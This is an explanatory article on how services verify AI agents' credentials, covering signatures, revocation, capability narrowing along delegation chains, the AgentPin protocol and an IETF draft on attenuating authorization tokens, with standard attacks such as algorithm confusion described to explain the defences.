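# How to verify an AI agent's credential: signatures, revocation, capability limits and delegation chains

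## What a verifier must decide before trusting an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files, calling other programs, filling in forms and buying things. When an agent requests something from another organisation's computers, it can present a credential, which is a signed statement that names its issuer, the agent, what the agent may do and for how long. The service that receives the credential is the verifier, and it must decide whether to accept it. As of late 2026, no adopted standard covers that whole decision for agents that work across company boundaries, though many people have drafted parts of one.

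*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) starts with the example of a car rental. A person asks a general assistant to arrange a car. The assistant passes the job to a specialised booking agent run by a different company, and the booking agent calls the rental service. The person has no relationship with the booking company and has never instructed its agent. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Hassan is its only author, and no organisation has adopted it.

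Without a proper credential, the rental service can know very little about this request. It may receive an API key, which is a fixed secret string that opens an account, or a bearer token, which is a credential that works for whoever presents it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the bad habits of early agent deployments, points out that neither one proves who is calling. Many people go further and give the agent their own password. The service then sees what looks like the customer logging in, and may have no way to tell that it is dealing with software.

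Hassan wants the rental service to be able to verify, without contacting any of the parties, that the authority came from the person and that nobody along the way expanded it. Cryptography provides much of this, but less than people often assume.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

A key pair is two related long numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key with anyone who needs it. The owner can use the private key to compute a digital signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can run a check that succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature over exactly that message. The scheme works only if it is impractical to derive the private key from the public one.

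A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and finding two inputs that share a fingerprint is impractical. Signature schemes hash the document first so that the slow arithmetic runs only on the fingerprint. A verifier can also use a hash by itself to check that the file it fetched today is the one somebody vouched for last week.

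Suzuki and Abe (2026), in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*, explain that a signature establishes only that whoever controls the private key signed the content and that the content has not changed since. It does not establish what the signer meant by the content or whether the verifier should accept the claim. Their main cases are learners' credentials, but the same limit applies to agents. Anyone can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, write "this agent may rent cars on Alice's account" and sign it, and the signature will pass verification.

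So the verifier needs a trust anchor, a public key or other starting point that it has decided in advance to trust. Suzuki and Abe treat this kind of trust as an act of acceptance that can't be calculated from anything else. Hassan's draft likewise requires the verifier to get the root issuer's public key from a source it has configured, never from the message it is checking.

A common format for credentials is the JSON Web Token, which Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, set out as an IETF standard. In its usual signed form the token has three parts: a header that names the signature algorithm, a body of named fields, and the signature. Four of the fields matter most here. A token for the booking agent might fill them in like this:

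| Field | Meaning | In the car rental |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | who issued the token | the company that runs the assistant |
| sub (subject) | whom or what the token is about | the booking agent |
| aud (audience) | who should accept it | the rental service |
| exp (expiry) | when it stops being valid | 11:00 on 1 November 2026 |

All of these fields are optional in the standard, and software that follows it must ignore any field it does not understand unless the application has stricter rules. A valid token can therefore have no expiry and no audience, and a spending limit has no effect if it is in a field the verifier's software does not recognize. People designing credentials for agents have to add those stricter rules.

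They also have to distinguish identity from authority. Identity is which agent this is and who runs it. Authority is what the agent may do and who had the right to allow it. Even if the booking agent proved that it belongs to its company, the rental service would still not know whether anybody wants a car. An API key has the opposite problem, because it grants access without identifying the caller.

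An agent's authority consists of capabilities and constraints. A capability is a named permission, such as creating a booking. A constraint limits how the agent may use that permission, for instance by setting a maximum amount or an end time. When one party grants authority to another, who then passes it on, the grants form a delegation chain. Each grant is a link in the chain.

### The verifier's questions

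1. Is the credential well formed? The verifier reads it into its fields and refuses it if a required field is missing, or if the same field appears twice, because two programs might then read two different values.
2. Who signed it? The signature has to pass under a public key that the verifier can trace back to a trust anchor.
3. Is it current? The verifier compares the expiry with its own clock.
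4. Is it meant for me? A token that the booking agent obtained for use at a hotel should be worthless at the rental service, or else a dishonest hotel could present it there.
5. Has anyone withdrawn it? Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential, agent or key before its stated expiry.
6. Does it claim more than was granted? An organisation may publish a declaration of which agents it runs and what each may do, and a credential that goes beyond the declaration should fail even when its signature is good.
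7. Is every link in the chain sound? The party that received one grant must be the party that signed the next, and must pass on no more than it held.
8. Does the presenter hold the key? Proof of possession is a fresh signature made with the private key that belongs to the credential, which a thief with only a copy of the credential cannot produce.
9. Does this request fall within the grant? A credential for booking a car does not cover paying for it.

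The verifier can answer some of these from the credential, a clock and a few stored keys. It cannot check revocation this way, because a credential cannot show that it was withdrawn after it was signed. The verifier must either ask the issuer or a registry, which takes time and reveals to that party where the agent is being used, or keep a revocation list that may be out of date. Hassan's draft, which aims to let verifiers check credentials without contacting anyone, has no revocation and relies on short expiry times. If someone steals a one-hour chain in its first minute, the draft gives the issuer no way to stop its use during the remaining 59 minutes.

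If a design does include revocation, someone must also decide what happens when the registry does not respond. The safer choice is to fail closed, which means refusing the request whenever a check cannot be completed. But a registry outage then blocks honest customers too.

A service can still refuse an agent whose credential passes every check. The rental company may refuse to rent to drivers under 25, whoever sent the agent. Hassan puts the service's own policy last, after every other check has succeeded.

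### What "no more than was granted" means

The verifier checks that the capabilities in each grant are a subset of the delegator's, meaning that the delegator holds every capability it passes on. In Hassan's worked example, the person grants the assistant three capabilities: booking:read, booking:create and payment:authorize. The assistant grants the booking agent only the first two. Both were in the person's grant, so the assistant's grant passes. The rental service will accept the booking but refuse any payment on that chain.

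Constraints need a different comparison because they contain values. One constraint is at least as strict as another if it allows only values that the other also allows. In the same example, the person requires a credential at least 90 days old. (In one set-up that Hassan suggests, the age would be the time since the last SIM card change, because a very recent change can mean that someone has taken over the phone number.) The assistant raises the minimum to 180 days. Any credential at least 180 days old is also at least 90 days old, so the new constraint is at least as strict. If the assistant instead lowered the minimum to 30 days, it would allow a 40-day-old credential, which the person's rule excludes, and the rental service would have to reject the chain.

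Strictness is better defined by the values a limit allows than by the size of its number, because raising a minimum age makes the limit stricter, while raising a maximum price makes it looser.

Passing on equal or less authority than one holds is called narrowing, or attenuation in the technical literature. Both comparisons are transitive, so if C₂ ⊆ C₁ and C₁ ⊆ C₀, then C₂ ⊆ C₀. A verifier that compares each grant with the one before it can therefore confirm that the last grant lies within the first, however long the chain is. Comparing only the last two grants cannot confirm this. Suppose the booking agent delegates to a third agent and adds back payment:authorize, which the assistant had withheld, and the third agent passes everything unchanged to a fourth. The last two grants match, so a verifier that compares only those two would let the fourth agent spend money without the assistant's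 authorization.

### Where these checks come from

Web browsers were validating chains of signatures long before AI agents existed. When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents a certificate that ties its name to a public key. A certificate authority has signed that certificate, often through one or more intermediate authorities. RFC 5280, an IETF standard that Cooper and colleagues published in 2008, specifies how to validate such a chain. The software starts with the name and public key of a trust anchor. For each certificate, it checks the signature with the key it currently holds, the dates, the revocation status, and that the issuer's name matches the subject of the previous certificate. It then uses that certificate's public key to check the next one. An intermediate certificate must also carry permission to issue others, and it can limit both the number of further intermediates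 and the names they may certify. Agent designs use almost the same procedure, but it only establishes that a key belongs to a named party and doesn't determine what that party is authorized to do.

SPKI, which Ellison and colleagues described for the IETF in 1999, came from a separate line of work on authority and put permissions directly into certificates. Each certificate has an issuer I, a subject S, a flag D for whether the subject may delegate, an authorization A and a validity period V. Two certificates combine into (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂), provided that S₁ = I₂ and D₁ allows delegation. If the second certificate grants more than the first, only the overlap counts, whereas Hassan's draft would reject the whole chain. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow its permissions without asking the issuer. The issuer computes a keyed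 hash of the token's identifier with a secret key. Whoever adds a restriction hashes it using the current hash as the key, and passes on only the new result. Any holder can add a restriction, while removing one would require reversing the hash. But checking a macaroon takes the original secret, so a rental company could not check one from a stranger. Biscuit, a later open-source format, replaces the keyed hashes with public-key signatures, and each block of the token names the public key that must sign the next. Holders can still narrow the token offline, and any verifier with the issuer's public key can check the result.

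### How things stand in late 2026

In February 2026, NIST asked the public how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle delegation when an agent acts on somebody's behalf. The questions appeared in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a demonstration project. The paper concentrated on agents inside an enterprise and left external agents from untrusted sources, which is what the booking agent is to the rental service, for a possible later round.

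Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal replies. The digital-identity company SpruceID asked for authorization policies in the form of signed files that different systems can check independently. Two industry coalitions wanted the limits of each delegation to be auditable, according to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. More respondents favored extending today's standards than starting over, Galluzzo told a conference session covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST has also decided to include consumer uses, which brings the project closer to the car rental.

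On 27 October NIST published ten principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. They treat each agent as an accountable identity of its own, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The planned result is a practice guide with example implementations. (Readers who look for the project will find it under "SI", for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

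At a webinar on 11 November, World Bank senior digital specialist Marie Eichholtzer graded how well existing public systems can answer the questions a government service must ask before it lets an agent act. The grades appear in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. National ID systems got a "strong" for authenticating the person who approves an action. Eichholtzer gave a "partial" for showing whom the agent acts for and a "weak" for proof that someone may represent a company, since often only administrative records support it. Confirming that a specific action is within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

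These grades come from one specialist's talk and concern public infrastructure, so we can't infer much from them about what a well-equipped private company could do. But they fall steadily as the question moves from who a person is to what an agent may do. Some countries have parts of the answer. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, for example, lets an online service check in real time whether someone may act for another person or an organisation. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, has set up a focus group to work on the rest. The group cannot issue binding standards, but it passes its reports to bodies that can. It has asked governments for one-page use cases and scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris, and another for January 2027 in Geneva.

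## AgentPin: checking a credential against what the organisation published

AgentPin is an open-source protocol for checking whether an agent claims capabilities beyond those its organisation has declared for it. The organisation lists its agents, their public keys and their capabilities in a declaration on its website. When one of those agents presents a credential to another company's service, the service fetches the declaration and compares the credential with it. Jascha Wanger of ThirdKey, which makes security software for agents, publishes the code in Rust, JavaScript, Python and Go.

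According to ThirdKey's *AgentPin* README, every participating domain publishes its declaration and revocation list at fixed paths, /.well-known/agent-identity.json and /.well-known/agent-identity-revocations.json. A verifier that knows an organisation's domain can therefore find both files without a central directory. The credential is a JSON Web Token with added fields for the agent's capabilities, constraints and delegation chain.

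The Python package had reached version 0.3.0 by June 2026, and the README from February labels the specification a draft. There is little sign that anyone outside ThirdKey relies on AgentPin. In July, ThirdKey's page on the code-sharing site GitHub showed 4 stars (a rough count of interested developers) for AgentPin and 53 for Symbiont, the company's software for running agents. ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for AI assistants, counted 687 downloads of ThirdKey's *AgentPin Development Skills Guide*. But the guide only teaches assistants how to use AgentPin, so the downloads aren't evidence that any service uses it to check credentials.

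### The twelve checks

ThirdKey describes verification as a 12-step process. ThirdKey's *AgentPin Development Skills Guide* gives little more than the name of each step, but the purpose is usually clear from what the verifier compares:

1. Parse the token. A credential that does not split into a header, a body and a signature goes no further.
2. Check the algorithm named in the header. AgentPin allows only one, so an attacker cannot pick a weaker test.
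3. Verify the signature. This stops people from altering a credential, or from writing one without the private key.
4. Read the issuer's domain. Without a domain, the verifier has no declaration to compare the credential with.
5. Fetch the declaration. This stops a credential from an organisation that has published nothing.
6. Check the domain binding. The declaration has to belong to the domain in the credential, so one company cannot pass off another's file as its own.
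7. Match the key. The key behind the signature must appear in the declaration, which stops an attacker who signs with a key pair made at home.
8. Compare the key with the one the verifier saw on first contact. This catches a key that somebody has quietly replaced.
9. Check the expiry time. This stops old credentials.
10. Check the revocation list. This stops credentials, agents and keys that the organisation has withdrawn.
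11. Compare the capabilities with the declaration. This stops an agent from claiming extra permissions.
12. Verify the delegation chain, if there is one. This stops a grant that the delegator never signed, or one that adds authority.

The README orders the steps differently, with the expiry check before the fetch, the fetch before the signature check, and the comparison with the first key near the end. It also checks whether the agent's status is still active and whether the credential is meant for this verifier, neither of which is in the guide's list. Leaving out the audience check would be a serious mistake, because a dishonest hotel could then reuse the booking agent's credential at the rental service. ThirdKey's *Security Best Practices* does tell verifiers to check the audience. It lists the capability comparison as step 10, while the developer guide lists it as step 11, so programmers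 shouldn't rely on the step numbers.

Neither list includes proof of possession. AgentPin offers it separately, as an exchange in which one side sends a random 128-bit number and the other signs it.

### Why the order matters

If a credential has to pass every check, the order of the checks doesn't change the verdict. An expired credential fails whether the verifier checks the date first or last. The order still matters because some checks need information from another check, and some have lasting side effects, such as contacting a server or storing a key.

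To verify a signature, the verifier needs the right public key, which in AgentPin is in the declaration. The developer guide lists the signature check as step 3 and fetching the declaration as step 5. That order can work in AgentPin's offline mode, where the verifier already has a copy of the declaration, but as written it can't work for a credential from a stranger. A programmer might try to fix this by taking the key from the credential itself, but then an attacker could include their own key, and the verifier couldn't rely on a valid signature until step 7. The README's order avoids the problem.

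Whatever order the checks run in, the verifier must read the issuer's domain from the credential before verifying it, because it needs the domain to find the declaration. Until the credential is verified, the verifier can safely use the domain only for that lookup. If an attacker writes bank.example in the issuer field, the verifier fetches the bank's key and the attacker's signature fails the check. If the attacker writes a domain they own, the signature passes, but the verifier has learned only that the domain's owner vouches for the agent.

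The fetch is risky because anyone who sends a junk credential can make the verifier contact a server of their choice, possibly one inside the verifier's own network. ThirdKey requires verifiers to refuse redirects, which blocks one way of doing this. Verifiers would also be wise to block internal addresses and limit the number of fetches. Checking the expiry time first helps too, since the verifier can discard expired credentials without fetching anything. An attacker could forge a later expiry date to pass that check, but the credential would then fail the signature check.

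The developer guide puts storing a key before checking whether it has been revoked, so a verifier can end up keeping a revoked key. Suppose the organisation has revoked an old key but not yet removed it from the declaration, and a new verifier receives a credential signed with that key. If the software stores the key at step 8, the verifier will refuse the credential at step 10 but keep the revoked key on file. The organisation's good key will then look like an impostor's. The README prevents this by putting the revocation check first.

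### Why AgentPin accepts only one algorithm

The header of a JSON Web Token specifies the algorithm for checking its signature. Because the sender writes the header, a verifier that relies on it lets the sender choose how the signature is checked. Security engineers call the resulting attacks algorithm confusion.

In the simplest version, the attacker writes "none" as the algorithm in the credential's header and sends no signature. A subtler version names HS256, an algorithm that uses the same secret to make and check a keyed hash. Suppose the verifier expects a public-key signature and passes the organisation's public key to its token software. If the header names HS256, software that accepts whichever algorithm the header names will use that public key as the shared secret. Because anyone can get the public key, the attacker can compute a matching hash for any credential they like.

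AgentPin accepts only ES256, a public-key signature scheme that uses the P-256 elliptic curve and the SHA-256 hash. According to *Add Go SDK (P1.1)*, a merged code change (jaschadub, 2026), the Go version rejects every other algorithm, and every token not labelled as an AgentPin credential, before it processes the signature. Its tests include "none", HS256, two other public-key algorithms and an empty field.

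This strictness has some drawbacks. ThirdKey wrote its own token code instead of using an established library, so it has to find its own mistakes. When it added the Go version, its developers counted 106 passing tests for Go and 135 for Rust. AgentPin also stores signatures in a format called DER, while the JSON Web Token family of standards prescribes a plain 64-byte form for ES256, so ordinary token software can't check an AgentPin signature without converting it. If ES256 needed replacing, verifiers would have to update before issuers could switch.

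### Four credentials against one declaration

Suppose example.com runs an agent called scout, which may read data and write reports, using credentials that last at most an hour. In the format from ThirdKey's developer guide, the relevant part of the declaration would be:

```json
{
  "domain": "example.com",
  "agents": [{
    "agent_id": "scout",
    "capabilities": ["read:data", "write:reports"],
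    "constraints": { "max_ttl_secs": 3600 }
  }]
}
```

Let D be the set of declared capabilities and C the set that the credential claims. The verifier requires C ⊆ D. Another way to put this is that C \ D, whatever remains of C after removing everything in D, must be empty. The credential's lifetime must also be no more than 3,600 seconds. Four credentials, all with good signatures, would fare as follows:

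| Credential | Claimed capabilities | Lifetime | What exceeds the declaration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | read:data, write:reports | 3,600 s | nothing | accept |
| Extra capability | read:data, write:reports, delete:data | 3,600 s | delete:data | refuse |
| Wildcard | read:* | 1,800 s | read:* | refuse |
| Day-long | read:data | 86,400 s | 82,800 s of lifetime | refuse |

The day-long credential passes the capability check and fails only because its lifetime exceeds the one-hour limit. The verifier should measure that lifetime from issue to expiry. If it measured from the current time instead, the credential would seem to meet the limit during its last hour.

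The verifier must apply the organisation's lifetime limit as well as its own. The example verifier settings in ThirdKey's Python package, *agentpin*, cap lifetimes at 24 hours (86,400 seconds) and allow clocks to differ by 60 seconds. A verifier that applied only this cap would accept the day-long credential, because its lifetime does not exceed 86,400 seconds. The correct limit is the smaller of the two, min(3,600, 86,400) = 3,600 seconds.

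Wildcards are harder to check. An asterisk usually means "anything", so read:* would cover read:data, read:payroll and whatever else the service holds. A credential claiming read:* fails if the verifier compares capabilities as plain text, because read:* is not in D, and also fails if the verifier works out what the wildcard covers, because read:payroll is not in D. The two methods disagree when the declaration contains the wildcard. If the organisation declares read:* and the agent claims read:data, a verifier that compares plain text rejects a legitimate request, while one that works out what the wildcard covers accepts it.

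To compare capabilities by meaning, let M(X) be the set of all exact permissions that a set of capabilities X covers. The verifier should require M(C) ⊆ M(D), where C is the set of claimed capabilities and D is the declared set. A programmer can easily get the direction wrong by treating each claimed capability as a pattern and checking whether any declared capability matches it. If an agent claims read:* and the organisation declared only read:data, that check passes, and the verifier accepts an agent that claims the right to read everything.

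ThirdKey's security guide warns against issuing a day-long credential for read:* and write:*, but gives no rule for matching wildcards. Some declarations in its developer guide list "read" with no resource, so it is unclear whether "read" includes read:data. *Capability Tokens* sets out the access rules for Scarab-Runtime, another system that runs agents. Under those rules, fs.read on its own allows reading any file, while fs.write:/home/agent/** allows writing anywhere under one folder, so a verifier would be wrong to treat the shorter name as the narrower permission. The verifier also needs to resolve paths before comparing them, because /home/agent/../admin begins with the permitted folder but points to /home/admin, which is outside it.

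Constraints need a comparison for each type of limit. With a maximum, the credential's number must be no higher than the declaration's. With a list of allowed items, the credential's list must be a subset, although AgentPin has an exception here. In its list of domains that an agent may deal with, an empty list means no restriction. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a simple subset test would accept a credential that allows every domain against a declaration that allows only one. Software that takes the overlap of two lists faces the same trap, since two lists with nothing in common also produce an empty list, and the software must not treat that as permission to go anywhere. (A separate design, Attenuating Authorization Tokens, has formal rules for comparing constraints, and designs differ on what an omitted constraint means.)

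Although the same organisation writes both the declaration and the credential, comparing them is useful when the two are under separate control. A thief who steals the signing key but cannot change the website can claim only the capabilities listed in the declaration. The comparison also catches overly broad credentials that the organisation's own software issues by mistake. It does not protect against an intruder who controls the website and can rewrite the declaration, including its keys.

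### Makers and deployers

One company often builds an agent that another company runs. ThirdKey calls them the maker and the deployer. For example, a software firm might make a reporting agent that a travel company deploys. The travel company issues the credential, but a service may want to confirm that the software firm agreed to this arrangement.

For that purpose the credential includes a delegation chain with a maker attestation, which is a signature from the software firm. The travel company can't forge it without the firm's private key. As in Hassan's draft, capabilities may only narrow along the chain. An organisation can also use its declaration to set a maximum depth for chains, which is 2 in the Python package's example.

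In its security guide, ThirdKey presents the attestation as the defence against an agent that claims authorization from an operator who never gave it. That seems to overstate the protection, because the attestation only proves the maker's consent. If the agent is going to read a customer's data, it needs the customer's consent, and the customer may have signed nothing. The developer guide also describes chains in which one agent delegates to a sub-agent. Each delegator signs its own link in the chain, so the verifier can at least confirm that the delegator agreed to pass on the authority.

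### Trusting the first key

A verifier that fetches a declaration sees the current version of the website, which an intruder may have altered. AgentPin therefore has the verifier remember keys, a practice called key pinning or trust on first use. The first time the verifier successfully checks a credential from a domain, it stores a fingerprint of the public key. If a later key from that domain doesn't match the fingerprint, verification fails, and ThirdKey wants a person to investigate before accepting the new key.

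If someone breaks into example.com in March and replaces its key with their own, a verifier will detect the change only if it stored the real key during an earlier contact.

An automated review, ClawHub's *AgentPin* (2026), warns that a bad first key could make a verifier trust the wrong key until somebody corrects the stored record. While an intruder controls the organisation's website, the false key matches both the declaration published there and the verifier's record, so the intruder's credentials pass. Once the organisation restores its real declaration and the verifier fetches it, those credentials fail because the intruder's key is no longer listed. The organisation's own credentials also fail, because its real key doesn't match the false one on record. Its agents stay locked out until a person corrects the record, though the lockout is at least a sign that something went wrong.

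Organisations also replace keys for legitimate reasons. ThirdKey recommends a new production key every 6 to 12 months, and immediately after a suspected theft. The organisation adds the new key to its declaration, starts signing with it, and later revokes and removes the old one. Each verifier must also add the new key to its own records, after confirming the change through another channel, such as a phone call. A service that deals with 50 organisations would have 100 changes to confirm each year if each organisation changed keys twice a year. If staff get used to approving changes without confirming them, they may eventually approve an intruder's key.

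The declaration in AgentPin's developer guide has a separate public key for each agent, but the verifier stores keys by domain and rejects a different key from the same domain. If an organisation has two agents with separate keys, verifiers could refuse the second agent until someone adds its key by hand.

Programmers can also lose the protection by copying the quick-start code. The Python and JavaScript examples create an empty record of keys for each verification. Unless the program saves that record and loads it next time, as the security guide recommends, it will treat every contact as the first and never detect a changed key.

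### How out of date the verifier can be

AgentPin's server lets verifiers reuse a copy of the declaration for 3,600 seconds and a copy of the revocation list for 300 seconds. Suppose a verifier fetches both at 14:00:00, and one second later the organisation revokes one agent and removes a capability from another. The verifier may keep accepting the revoked agent until 14:05:00 and honouring the removed capability until 15:00:00. An agent that sends ten requests a second could make about 3,000 requests in the first case and 36,000 in the second.

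An organisation that needs to revoke something quickly should therefore use the revocation list, not just edit its declaration. But the list covers only whole credentials, agents and keys, so to withdraw one capability within five minutes, the organisation would have to revoke every credential that includes it, or revoke the agent.

ThirdKey requires verifiers to check revocation every time, even when they already have the declaration, but a check against a stored list can miss revocations from the last five minutes. This is still a large improvement on Hassan's draft, which has no revocation. Checking revocation makes less difference for very short-lived credentials, such as the 300-second ones ThirdKey recommends for a single call, because they may expire before the verifier fetches a new list.

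These figures apply only if the verifier checks the revocation list. The quick-start code for offline checks doesn't supply one, so a programmer who copies it skips the revocation check. AgentPin also offers trust bundles, which package declarations and revocation lists for systems with no internet connection. A verifier that uses a week-old bundle will miss anything the organisation has revoked during that week.

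### What control of a domain proves

AgentPin relies on HTTPS to get the declaration from the right domain. The website's certificate shows that a certificate authority accepted that the site's operator controls the domain. So when an AgentPin credential passes, the verifier knows that someone who could publish files on example.com declared the credential's signing key and listed those capabilities for the agent.

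Passing all twelve checks doesn't establish who controls the domain, which could be a registered company, a private individual or a criminal. Anyone can buy a domain that looks like a well-known company's, publish a valid declaration there and pass. If a company lets its domain lapse, the next buyer can publish a new declaration, and only verifiers that have stored the old key would detect the change. The rental service still has to decide which domains to deal with.

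Control of a domain also depends on the registrar, the company that registers the domain name. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), which proposes a different kind of agent credential, accepts that a domain with HTTPS can reliably identify an agent and suggests giving each agent its own subdomain and certificate. It adds that registrars then become the central parties. Someone who tricks a registrar into transferring example.com gains control of everything AgentPin looks up there.

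As a partial safeguard, version 0.3 lets an organisation put its key's fingerprint in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, as well as on its website. The verifier rejects the credential if the DNS record exists but doesn't match the declaration, and carries on as before if there is no record. According to jaschadub, this protects against a hacked web host or a certificate issued to the wrong person, but not against an attacker who controls both the website and the DNS, or who tampers with the verifier's own DNS lookups. It also helps on first contact, when the verifier has no stored key to compare.

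*AIP* (2026), another design for agent identity, has organisations sign the identity document itself, so a verifier that already has the right key can detect tampering even if someone takes over the domain. The signature doesn't help much on first contact, because an intruder who replaces the document can put in a new key and sign with that.

Even an honest organisation with a secure domain can declare only what its own agents may do, so the rental service could not tell from a perfect match with the booking company's declaration whether the customer had asked for a car. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens*, authority comes from the human user instead, so a service such as a bank must already have that user's public key on file before it can recognise a credential that the user's agent presents.

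## Attenuating Authorization Tokens: proving that each delegation only narrows

To confirm that a customer asked for a car, the rental service needs the grants themselves, in a format that lets it compare each grant with the one before. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes such a format. Any agent that holds a token can create an equal or narrower token for the next agent without contacting the issuer. A verifier that has the issuer's public key can check the whole chain offline.

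The document is an Internet-Draft, like Hassan's. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, a company that makes authorization software for agents, and published version 01 on 15 June 2026. The draft extends OAuth, a family of IETF standards through which one program gets limited access to an account on another service. Tenuo tells developers that the IETF's OAuth working group is standardizing the format, but the IETF lists the draft as an individual submission, and no group has adopted it. Version 01 was still the latest in October and expires on 17 December 2026. The draft has attracted a little outside interest. *Delegation Grant Profile v0.1*, a specification from another project, requires its tokens to pass the verification algorithm from version 00 unmodified.

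### What a token contains

Niyikiza uses JSON Web Tokens that list the tools an agent may call. A tool is a function such as read_file, and an argument is a value the agent passes to it, such as the file's path. The token can constrain each argument. If it constrains any of a tool's arguments, the verifier must refuse a call that leaves out a constrained argument or includes an argument the token doesn't mention. If the token lists a tool with no constraints, the agent may call it with any arguments.

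Each token also contains its holder's public key, in a field called cnf. The issuer signs the first token in a chain, the root. To delegate, the root's holder writes a new token containing the next agent's public key and signs it with its own private key. The new token is the child, and the token it came from is the parent. The agent that makes the request presents every token in the chain, from the root to its own token, the leaf.

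The chain shows which keys passed on the authority, but not who owns them. Niyikiza deliberately leaves out the subject field because any agent along the chain could write any name there. A rental service that wants to know which company runs the booking agent needs another source, such as an AgentPin declaration. It also has to trust that the root issuer obtained the customer's consent, which happens before the chain begins.

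### The six rules

Every link must satisfy six rules, which the draft calls invariants. In the formulas, P is the parent, C is the child, and P.exp is the parent's expiry time.

1. Delegation authority: C.iss = thumbprint(P.cnf), where the thumbprint is a hash of the key, and C's signature must pass under P.cnf. This stops someone who has copied a parent token, but lacks its holder's private key, from making children of it.
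2. Depth: C.del_depth = P.del_depth + 1, and C.del_depth ≤ C.del_max_depth ≤ P.del_max_depth. The root has depth 0. This stops agents from delegating further than the issuer allowed.
3. Lifetime: P.iat ≤ C.iat < C.exp ≤ P.exp, where iat is the time of issue, and C.exp must be in the future. This stops an agent from extending its authority by passing it on shortly before it expires.
4. Capability: tools(C) ⊆ tools(P), and for every tool in C, constraints(C) ⊑ constraints(P), where ⊑ means "at least as strict as". This stops an agent from adding a tool or loosening a limit.
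5. Hash link: C.par_hash = SHA-256(P), computed over the parent's header and body. This stops someone from presenting a child under a different parent.
6. Proof of possession: the signature on the request must pass under leaf.cnf. This stops a thief who has only a copy of the chain.

The depth limit saves the verifier from checking very long chains and limits how many agents the verifier has to trust. Suppose a root token allows payments to either of two hotels, and an attacker owns one of them. If the attacker hijacks an agent in the middle of the chain, the agent can narrow the choice to the attacker's hotel, and every check will still pass. Niyikiza also warns against setting the limit too low, because agents that can't delegate properly are more likely to reuse a broad token.

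Verifiers must also cap the total lifetime of a token. Niyikiza recommends a maximum of 90 days and much shorter lifetimes in practice, with a leaf token lasting only as long as a single tool call should take.

### Why a signature does not identify the parent

A child token's signature shows which key signed it, but several tokens can be bound to the same key. Suppose a travel assistant uses one key for two customers, and Alice's grant A and Bob's grant B both allow it to book cars. The assistant derives a child token C from A and gives it to the booking agent. Alice then cancels her trip, and the rental service learns that it should no longer honour A.

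Without the hash link, the booking agent could present C under B instead of A. The signature on C would pass because A and B contain the same public key, and C is one level below B, just as it is below A. If C also expires no later than B and grants no capability that B lacks, it would pass every other comparison. The booking agent would gain no new capability, but the rental service would treat the agent as acting on Bob's grant. Bob might be billed, and withdrawing A would have no effect.

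Niyikiza calls this grant-context substitution. C prevents it by containing the hash of A. Even if A and B grant the same permissions, they have different token identifiers and therefore different hashes, so the verifier rejects C when it is paired with B. Each parent's body also includes its own parent's hash, so a leaf commits to every token above it, up to the root.

### Comparing constraints

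The verifier can compare tools easily, because their names must match character for character. Constraints need a separate rule for each type:

| Type | What it allows | When a child of the same type is at least as strict |
|---|---|---|
| exact | one value | the value is identical |
| range | numbers between two bounds | both bounds are equal or tighter |
| one_of | any value on a list | its list is a subset of the parent's |
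| not_one_of | any value not on a list | its list includes everything on the parent's |
| subset | a list made up only of allowed items | its allowed items are a subset of the parent's |
| contains | a list that includes every required item | its required items include all of the parent's |
| all | values that satisfy every clause | each parent clause has its own child clause that is at least as strict |
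| any | values that satisfy at least one clause | each child clause is at least as strict as some parent clause |

Subset and contains constraints both apply to lists, so they are easy to confuse. A subset constraint on an email's recipients might allow only Alice, Bob and Carol, and a child could narrow that to Alice and Bob. A contains constraint might require the recipients to include the compliance office. A child could also require the legal office, but could not drop the compliance office.

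For ranges, suppose the parent allows payments from 10 to 1,000 euros. A child that allows 50 to 500 passes, because 50 ≥ 10 and 500 ≤ 1,000. One that allows 50 to 1,200 fails, because it would permit a payment of 1,100. A child that sets only a maximum of 500 also fails. With no minimum, it would allow a payment of 5 euros, or even a negative amount, which poorly written payment software might treat as a refund.

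Bounds can also include or exclude their end value. If the parent's bound is "less than 1,000", a child's bound of "at most 1,000" fails because it adds the value 1,000. The draft is less clear about a child's bound of "at most 999", which is narrower but includes its end value where the parent's does not. The draft states that a bound may only become more restrictive in whether it includes its end value, but illustrates this only with bounds of equal value. Two programmers could reasonably disagree about whether that child passes.

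For an "all" constraint, the verifier has to pair each of the parent's clauses with a different child clause that is at least as strict. Suppose the parent requires an amount to be at most 100 and also at most 50, and the child requires it to be at most 40 and also at most 90. If the verifier pairs 100 with 40, it has to pair 50 with 90, which fails because 90 is greater than 50. Swapping the pairs works, since 90 ≤ 100 and 40 ≤ 50. The verifier therefore has to try other pairings before it refuses.

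A child token may also change a constraint's type in a few cases. It can replace a range or a one_of list with one exact value that the parent allows, or replace a wildcard, which allows anything, with any other constraint. The verifier must reject any combination of parent and child types that no rule covers.

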